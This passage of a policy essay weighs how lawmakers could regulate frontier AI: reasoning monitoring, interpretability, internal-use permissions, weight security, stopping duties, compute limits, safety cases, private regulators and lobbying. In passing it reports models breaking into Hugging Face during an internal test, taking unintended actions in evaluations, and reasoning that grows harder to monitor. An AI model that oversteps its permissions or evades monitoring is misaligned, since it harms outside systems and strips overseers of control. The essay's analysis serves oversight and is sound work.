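Researchers have therefore tried to find out what a model is "thinking". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that reading it may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning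 of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law passed in 2025 had required companies to read their models' reasoning, it would have seemed sensible then, but it might already be losing its value.

Interpretability research instead examines the numbers a model computes while it works. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now focuses on research that could help safety work within 18 months. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had already dropped its most ambitious plans to reverse-engineer models and turned to more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven coauthors.

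Anthropic still needs interpretability to investigate why its models misbehave, but these decisions are strong evidence against a law that would require developers to prove alignment. Two of the best-equipped teams in the field cannot provide such proof, so companies would submit documents that no official could verify. A duty to search for misaligned behavior and report the findings is more realistic, because a developer can fulfill it without proving that it found every problem.

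### Use inside the company before release

Most safety rules take effect when a company publicly releases a model. Internal use has no comparable date, since engineers may give an unfinished version a small task one week and access to the company's software the next. Yet some of the danger arises during internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Outsiders usually learn of these incidents only if the company or a victim reports them.

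Requiring official approval for each internal use would interrupt ordinary research. If a developer made 50 versions of a model in a month and an official spent two days on each, the reviews would take 100 working days, and many of the versions would no longer exist by the end.

The law could instead attach duties to what the company permits a model to do. For example, a developer might have to complete its safety tests before letting any model change the company's training software or use the internet without supervision. Lawmakers can state this rule in advance and apply it equally to all large developers. Its success depends on the outside check, because only someone with access to internal records can tell when a model received a permission. The list of permissions would need revision as companies found new uses for their models, though less often than a list of tests.

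### How securely a company keeps its weights

Securing model weights comes closer to a general rule than most of these duties. Protecting valuable files is an old problem, and Schuett and colleagues note that national security experts have useful knowledge about it, some of which is classified. Securing weights is also among the highest-stakes duties, because thieves can remove a stolen model's protections.

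Effective controls depend on the details of each company's computers, which makes general rules difficult to write. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and a law limits data leaving the computers that store them to one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. If engineers then compress the model to a quarter of its size, the thief needs less than six days. A company that serves millions of customers from those computers may also be unable to comply with the limit, while another form of protection would suit it better.

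A more durable rule would describe the attacker and let the company choose the controls. The law could require a large developer to withstand a well-funded criminal group, or a foreign intelligence service in the case of the most capable models, and to have specialists attempt a theft every year. Similarly, the United States nuclear regulator describes the attackers that a plant must repel, and teams stage mock assaults. Detailed results of the attempted thefts would help real thieves, so they could not be made public, and a regulator or an assessor with security clearance would have to check them. Even then, a failed attempt would not prove that a better team would fail too.

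### When to stop

Anthropic's first safety policy promised a pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The promise was worded like a rule, but applying it required the company to judge both the abilities and the measures. A law with the same wording would stop rivals from continuing, since all developers would have to pause together, but it would not specify when.

Some duties to stop are easier to define. A law could forbid developers from releasing a model until they have finished the required tests and published the results. It could also require them to halt a test as soon as an agent attacks an outside system. The UK institute's quick halt in July suggests that such a duty is practical, but a company has to notice an attack before it can halt the test, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in too late.

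Deciding when a developer may resume after a halt is harder than deciding when it must stop, because somebody has to judge whether the developer understands what went wrong and has fixed it. A fixed waiting period of 30 days, for example, would be too long for a wrong setting that engineers can correct in an afternoon and too short for behavior that nobody can explain. Legislators can specify who makes the decision and what evidence they need, and can provide a time-limited emergency power for use against a developer that refuses to stop.

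### Is a crude limit better than none?

People who fear a catastrophe may reply that if nobody can measure the danger, the law should simply forbid training above a certain amount of computation. Such a ban would be clear, apply to everyone, and require no judgment about alignment. Even if the limit were somewhat wrong, it might still prevent the worst.

Proposed limits on training computation vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four name thresholds. Two would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and one above 10²⁴, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. The lowest would forbid even models trained with just over a tenth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk, while the highest would allow up to ten times the computation at which California's duties begin. To choose among these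 limits, lawmakers would have to make the same uncertain judgment about danger that a limit was supposed to avoid.

*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a limit on training works only if training dangerous models requires large groups of computers that officials can monitor, and if models below the limit remain harmless. Better training methods weaken the second condition. Distributed training threatens the first, because a developer could train one model across many small sites, each legal by itself.

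The possible countermeasures become more intrusive. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored sites or begin monitoring smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training. This sequence resembles Eucken's coal example, in which each control created the need for another, although here the first measure is a general rule. Governments may accept this sequence if the danger is great enough, but they should weigh the later controls when deciding whether to adopt the first rule.

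A limit can be cruder if crossing it triggers testing than if crossing it is forbidden. Suppose 20 new models a year exceed a threshold and only two of them are dangerous. If each must undergo $2 million of testing and reporting, the law wastes $36 million on the 18 harmless models, which is a small amount to spend on finding the other two. A ban would block the harmless models as well, and if each would bring $1 billion of benefits, society would lose $18 billion. The ban would still be worthwhile if each dangerous model had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, because it would prevent an expected loss of $100 billion. If the chance were 0.1 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of only $10 billion and do more harm than good.

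A crude threshold is therefore a sensible way to decide who must test and report. Using it as a ban is reasonable only for those who already believe that the chance of catastrophe is high, and even then it mainly delays the danger. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a tenfold margin of safety would last about two years.

### Safety cases

Lawmakers who cannot set a limit and do not want to rely on a vague principle can require the developer to argue that its model is safe enough, and let somebody competent examine the argument. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have used them since.

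A safety case begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that people cannot use it to get serious help with a biological weapon. A simplified case could run as follows:

1. The company expects about 1,000 attempts a year, based on its records of blocked requests.
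2. Its filter stops 99 percent of them, according to tests by outside attackers, which leaves ten.
3. Staff who monitor conversations catch nine of those ten before the user has learned enough to be dangerous.
4. About one attempt a year therefore succeeds, and the company explains why it considers this acceptable.

Setting the argument out like this makes it easier to find weaknesses that a test score alone would not reveal. An examiner would ask whether the filter and the monitoring fail independently. If the trick that fools the filter also fools the monitoring staff, all ten attempts might succeed. The examiner might also reject the last step, because one success a year could be far too many.

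Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a safety case before a developer releases a new frontier model. This duty does well on most of the five-part test. Lawmakers can state it in advance and apply it to every large developer, and each developer can choose its own safeguards and evidence. The duty would also last, because developers could update their arguments without lawmakers having to change the rule. Its weak point is the outside check, since only an expert can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

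Engineers speak of "paper safety" when a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think current work on AI safety cases could make this mistake. Much of it concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, and argues that the model is safe because tests revealed no serious problem. They reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout the design, and that tests are only part of the evidence. On this view, a developer should begin its safety case before training and record, for example, why it removed certain biological data or rejected a design whose reasoning would be hard to read.

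Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but a company that wants to release a model will still look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The law could counter this by requiring every case to include the strongest evidence against release, and by giving an assessor the right to add more.

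Some AI researchers have proposed turning successful safety cases into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose, because a safety case has to fit one system and its circumstances. Their objection is sound if the law copies the arguments, since developers would then repeat whatever had satisfied the last examiner. It is weaker against a law that fixes only which dangers a case must address and when the developer has to revise it. For instance, a chatbot's safety case would no longer be valid if the company gave the same model control of a bank's payment system, so the developer would have to write a new one first.

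## Who should update the rules as the technology changes?

A legislature can set safety duties in a statute and let a public office revise the technical details on a published schedule. Outside experts can help, but every method of revision gives the regulated companies some influence. That influence is hard to limit in frontier AI because so few companies develop it.

Eucken wanted constant policy, but detailed rules about AI tests soon go out of date. Lawmakers can deal with this by putting the lasting duty in the statute and letting others update the details. The statute might require every large developer to assess whether a new model gives laypeople real help toward a chemical weapon, a duty that could stay the same for decades. An office would decide each year what evidence the assessment needs, and the assessor would choose the questions for each model, changing them as often as every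 month.

Developers also need to know when changes will apply. Suppose a company starts training a model in March for release in October, and the office tightens the evidence requirements in July. If the new requirements applied at once, the company might have to repeat months of work. The law could let the company follow the requirements in force when training began, and leave urgent dangers to an emergency power.

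Existing laws provide for updates. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The European method is faster, while California's leaves elected lawmakers to decide which companies the law covers.

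### Agencies, standards bodies and codes

| Method | Who decides | How long a change takes | Where companies gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule-making | Officials, within limits set by statute | Often years | Comments, technical data and lawsuits |
| Technical standards | Committees of experts, many of whom work for the industry | Usually 18 to 36 months at the main international body | Committee seats |
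| Codes drafted with industry | Drafters chosen by officials, who then approve the text | About ten months for the EU's Code of Practice | Workshops, and the threat not to sign |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the goal and the regulator chooses the method | Perhaps weeks for a new test | Choice of regulator |

An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and explain its final choice, which companies can challenge in court. A small competitor can read the draft and object. But the process is slow. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first minimum requirements, so officials would depend heavily on the data developers gave them.

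Governments often leave the details of rules to standards bodies. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that this works when everybody agrees on the goal. For example, a private institute in Philadelphia drew up safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, and everybody agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. But how much risk the public should accept from an AI model is a political question, and engineers have no mandate to settle it.

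The standards bodies have not supplied much technical detail either. One international AI standard requires a business to adopt its own AI policy and objectives and document how it pursues them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen such standards, under a license that forbade them to share the texts. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that EU law relies on. Large companies also have an advantage on the committees that write standards, an objection Wörsdörfer raised about the European bodies.

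China has shown that a standards committee can be quick and precise when the government tells it what to measure. A 2024 document requires chatbot developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and at most 5 percent of the second. Inspectors can check these numbers easily, but developers compile the questions themselves and could choose easy ones.

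The EU's Code of Practice took less time to write than most standards because its drafters could consult the people who run the tests. But the Commission wanted the large developers to sign, so each could bargain by threatening not to, and Meta eventually did not sign. The next version's drafters could publish every company's proposed changes beside the final text, so that outsiders could see which companies got what they wanted.

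### Licensed private regulators

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, first circulated a proposal they call regulatory markets. A government sets target outcomes and licenses several private regulators, and every covered company must buy supervision from one of them. The regulators compete on cost and convenience, but one that misses the targets can lose its license.

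For tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, the system would work as follows:

1. The government sets a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company.
2. A public group of experts licenses those applicants whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not give such help.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed company, which designs and runs the tests.
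4. The experts keep checking the testers' work and make the license conditions more specific as they learn.

A tester could respond to a new jailbreak within weeks, without waiting for a new regulation. Several countries could also license the same tester while setting different goals, so a developer would not need a separate examination in each. Hadfield and Clark expect investors to fund better tests in the hope of profit, as they already do with better models.

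Competing regulators may have too few customers, however. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly sustain them, and six may also be too few. Suppose three regulators each supervise two developers, charge each developer $50 million a year and spend $80 million a year on staff and equipment. Losing one client would turn a regulator's $20 million profit into a $30 million loss, so it would be more reluctant to anger a client than a regulator with 200 clients, which could afford to lose a few.

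Officials would also struggle to judge the results. They can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but if there have been no AI-assisted epidemics to count, they have to judge the tests themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors intend.

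Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of this kind of arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise the company's own certification work. A government that used private regulators would therefore need fewer experts, but it would still need some to supervise them.

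California adopted a milder scheme in September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one law, SB 813, provides for independent verification organizations and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification scheme as voluntary. A developer that dislikes strict verifiers can therefore choose not to hire a verifier, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require it to hire one. Illinois went further in July by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

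### When a general rule covers six companies

General rules normally limit favoritism because lawmakers cannot foresee everyone the rules will affect, but in frontier AI they can. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits under the June draft in Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised that bill for covering only a "handful of companies".

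Lawmakers can thus favor a company without naming it. A developer that had spent $9.8 billion on AI in three years would fall just below the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold of $10 billion. Lowering the threshold to $9 billion could subject that developer to continuing assessment, and the developer and its rivals would know this before the vote.

A small group is also easier to organize, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. Suppose a weaker rule would save developers $60 million a year. Six developers would each gain $10 million, enough to pay for several lobbyists, while 600 would each gain only $100,000 and might leave the lobbying to others. If the weaker rule cost 300 million citizens 50 cents each, the public would lose $150 million, but hardly anyone would write to Congress over 50 cents.

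Eucken discussed an industry of about this size, a cement cartel with seven members. If the state dissolved the cartel, he expected the seven to behave almost as they would under competition, because the monopoly office might intervene at any time. But he also held that a state cannot supervise monopolies effectively where they dominate large parts of industry. Interest groups then have too much political influence, and officials who try to act get too little support. Frontier AI was already concentrated when lawmakers began to regulate it, so Eucken's argument gives reason to doubt that a new office could withstand pressure from the developers.

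A general rule still has advantages over a private deal. Competitors can read it, courts can enforce it, and it will apply to companies that do not yet exist. For comparison, the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, has covered non-American companies, although critics suspected lawmakers of choosing its thresholds to catch American ones. In 2023 the Commission designated only six firms, five of them American and the sixth the Chinese company ByteDance, and it added the Dutch-based Booking in 2024.

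Lawmakers can delay a rule's start date to make it harder for companies to tailor the rule to their advantage. A developer knows which threshold would suit it this year, but not whether it will be ahead or behind in three years, so it has more reason to accept a threshold that would be fair in either position. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions. The argument also supports Eucken's demand for constancy, since companies have fewer chances to tailor a threshold that officials review every three years than one reviewed every few months. Urgent duties, such as reporting incidents, should take effect sooner.

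### Evidence on lobbying

Companies have tried to shape AI law from the start. In 2023 *Time* published a document in which OpenAI had told European officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final EU Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This was what OpenAI had asked for, but other companies and several governments wanted it too, so the document does not prove that OpenAI's lobbying decided the matter.

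Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of industry influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies affect which problems officials think about, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Such interviews show where experts see influence, but not how much it changed any law.

Lobbying can also protect large companies from competition. *Taming Giants* (Küsters and Oakes, 2021) cites economic research that treats lobbying as a significant barrier to entry, because a newcomer cannot match an established company's political contacts. The paper compares the large technology companies' lobbying with that of the special interests that ordoliberals believed had overrun the Weimar Republic.

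However, the developers do not always want the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes many state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Lawmakers can learn much more when the leading companies disagree, because each side then has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's proposals.

Organizations other than developers also write the rules they want. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of California's bill. The January version would also have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The enacted law's title mentions only the verification organizations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2026). In November, Fathom (2026) announced that the governor's plan for carrying out the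 new laws reflected many of Fathom's recommendations. Lawmakers often need outside help with drafting, and they should at least publish the name of the group that helped, as California did.

### Do compliance costs shut out newcomers?

A duty that costs every company the same amount burdens small ones most. The best-known evidence comes from the EU's privacy law of 2018, which applies to small companies as well as large ones. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of the apps that left may have been abusing personal data, so their loss was not entirely harmful.

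Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that size thresholds spare newcomers these costs. This is convincing for direct costs. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. That support is harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden start-ups, because the bill would spare them its most expensive duties.

Thresholds can discourage growth, though. French labor law adds duties when a company reaches 50 employees, and unusually many French companies stop at 49. An AI developer has less reason to limit its growth. If it spent $1 billion over three years and crossing the threshold added $20 million, its expenses would rise by only 2 percent. Lawmakers would still have to count affiliated companies together so that a developer couldn't split itself up to stay below the threshold.

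Such exemptions need not violate Eucken's demand for equal rules. He wanted special supervision for companies with market power. His example was a factory that dominates the national supply of spiral springs, which could not avoid the monopoly office's supervision by pointing to its smaller competitors. Treating the factory differently was fair because its power was the reason for supervising it.

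Applied to AI, this reasoning justifies exempting small developers from expensive paperwork, but not from every duty to test. A company with too little revenue to afford an annual audit may still have a model that can help someone attack a power station. A small developer with a dangerous model should therefore have to test it, and a public laboratory could run the test free of charge so that the cost does not keep small developers out of the market.

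### Open-weight developers

Open-weight models make it easier to enter the market. A start-up can build on such a model without spending billions on training or asking a competitor for access. Eucken might have approved, since he considered requiring patent owners to license their inventions to every serious applicant.

But easier entry is no reason to exempt dangerous models from safety duties. An open-weight developer cannot monitor how strangers use their copies or switch the copies off, so most of its legal duties should apply before release. It would have to test what the model can do after someone has easily removed its safeguards, because some users will remove them. A closed developer could rely partly on monitoring but would have to show that it works. Both would have the same duty to assess the danger, but they would need different evidence because their models pose different risks.

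Open-source developers also need a say in revising the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the coalition that asked the White House to publish its review framework argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. An office could avoid this by publishing every draft and inviting small developers to test it on their own models before it takes effect.

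### The federal offices now proposed

Eucken wanted his monopoly office to be independent and outside the economics ministry. Proposals in Washington mostly give the task of updating the rules to the Commerce Department or leave the question open. Senator Cantwell's plan would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the plan as six principles for lawmakers and the executive.

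| Proposal | Who would be responsible | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A new under secretary of commerce | Write minimum requirements for safety frameworks after public comment |
| Senate draft (September) | Possibly the commerce secretary | Ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions; no agreement on who runs the tests |
| Cantwell's principles (October) | Federal government | Help test models under mandatory standards |
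| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Not yet specified | Oversee frameworks, incident reports and outside checks |

The FRONTIER Act is the most specific of these, but it would put the new office in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. A president could also dismiss the under secretary over an unwelcome decision. The department already employs people who test AI models, which is a practical reason to start there. Congress could move the office out once the office had enough staff of its own.

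A more independent office could have several directors with staggered terms, whom a president could remove only for misconduct. That protection has become unreliable in the United States. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed President Trump to remove members of several commissions who had similar protection, while they challenged their removal in court. Congress should therefore also limit what a director who gives in to the president could do. It could bar the office from granting exemptions to individual companies, and require it to publish the reasons for its decisions and a record of its meetings with lobbyists.

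### Experts and money

The office would also need its own experts. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit enough top engineers or give them the incentives to invent new methods of supervision. However, the UK AI Security Institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the nuclear industry's inspection body attracts experts by matching the industry's salaries. A public office would probably need an exemption from ordinary government pay scales.

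Experts at the office who hope to work for a developer later may treat it gently. A two-year ban on such jobs would reduce this temptation, but it could leave specialists without suitable work because the field has so few large employers. The office could pay former staff part of their salary during the ban.

A levy could cover these costs. If the covered developers together spent $150 billion a year on AI, a charge of 0.2 percent would raise $300 million. Congress should set the rate by statute, because negotiations over fees give companies influence. Industry fees supply nearly half of the US Food and Drug Administration's budget. The fee system has sped up drug reviews, but every five years the agency has to negotiate its performance goals with the drug companies it regulates.

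### Who holds the state to its own rules?

Governments also break rules they set for themselves. Germany, the home of ordoliberalism, had pressed for strict limits on government deficits in the euro area. When Germany and France exceeded the limits, EU finance ministers suspended the proceedings against both countries in November 2003. The EU's highest court annulled part of that decision, and governments then loosened the rules in 2005.

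A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. A president who supported a large AI developer could likewise decline to enforce an AI safety law.

Congress could reduce this risk by letting states and injured citizens sue when the office misses a deadline. It could also set a default rule that applies if officials do nothing. A 1984 hazardous waste law banned companies from burying certain wastes if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards in time, which gave the companies a reason to want the standards finished. Under a similar AI provision, if the office missed the deadline for publishing its annual testing requirements, each developer would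 have to accept whatever tests its outside assessor chose.

None of this can stop a legislature from repealing the law and abolishing the office. In his 1952 book, Eucken named scholarship and the churches alongside the state as powers that could help establish a good economic order. Scholars and churches can persuade voters and lawmakers, but they cannot make a government keep its rules.
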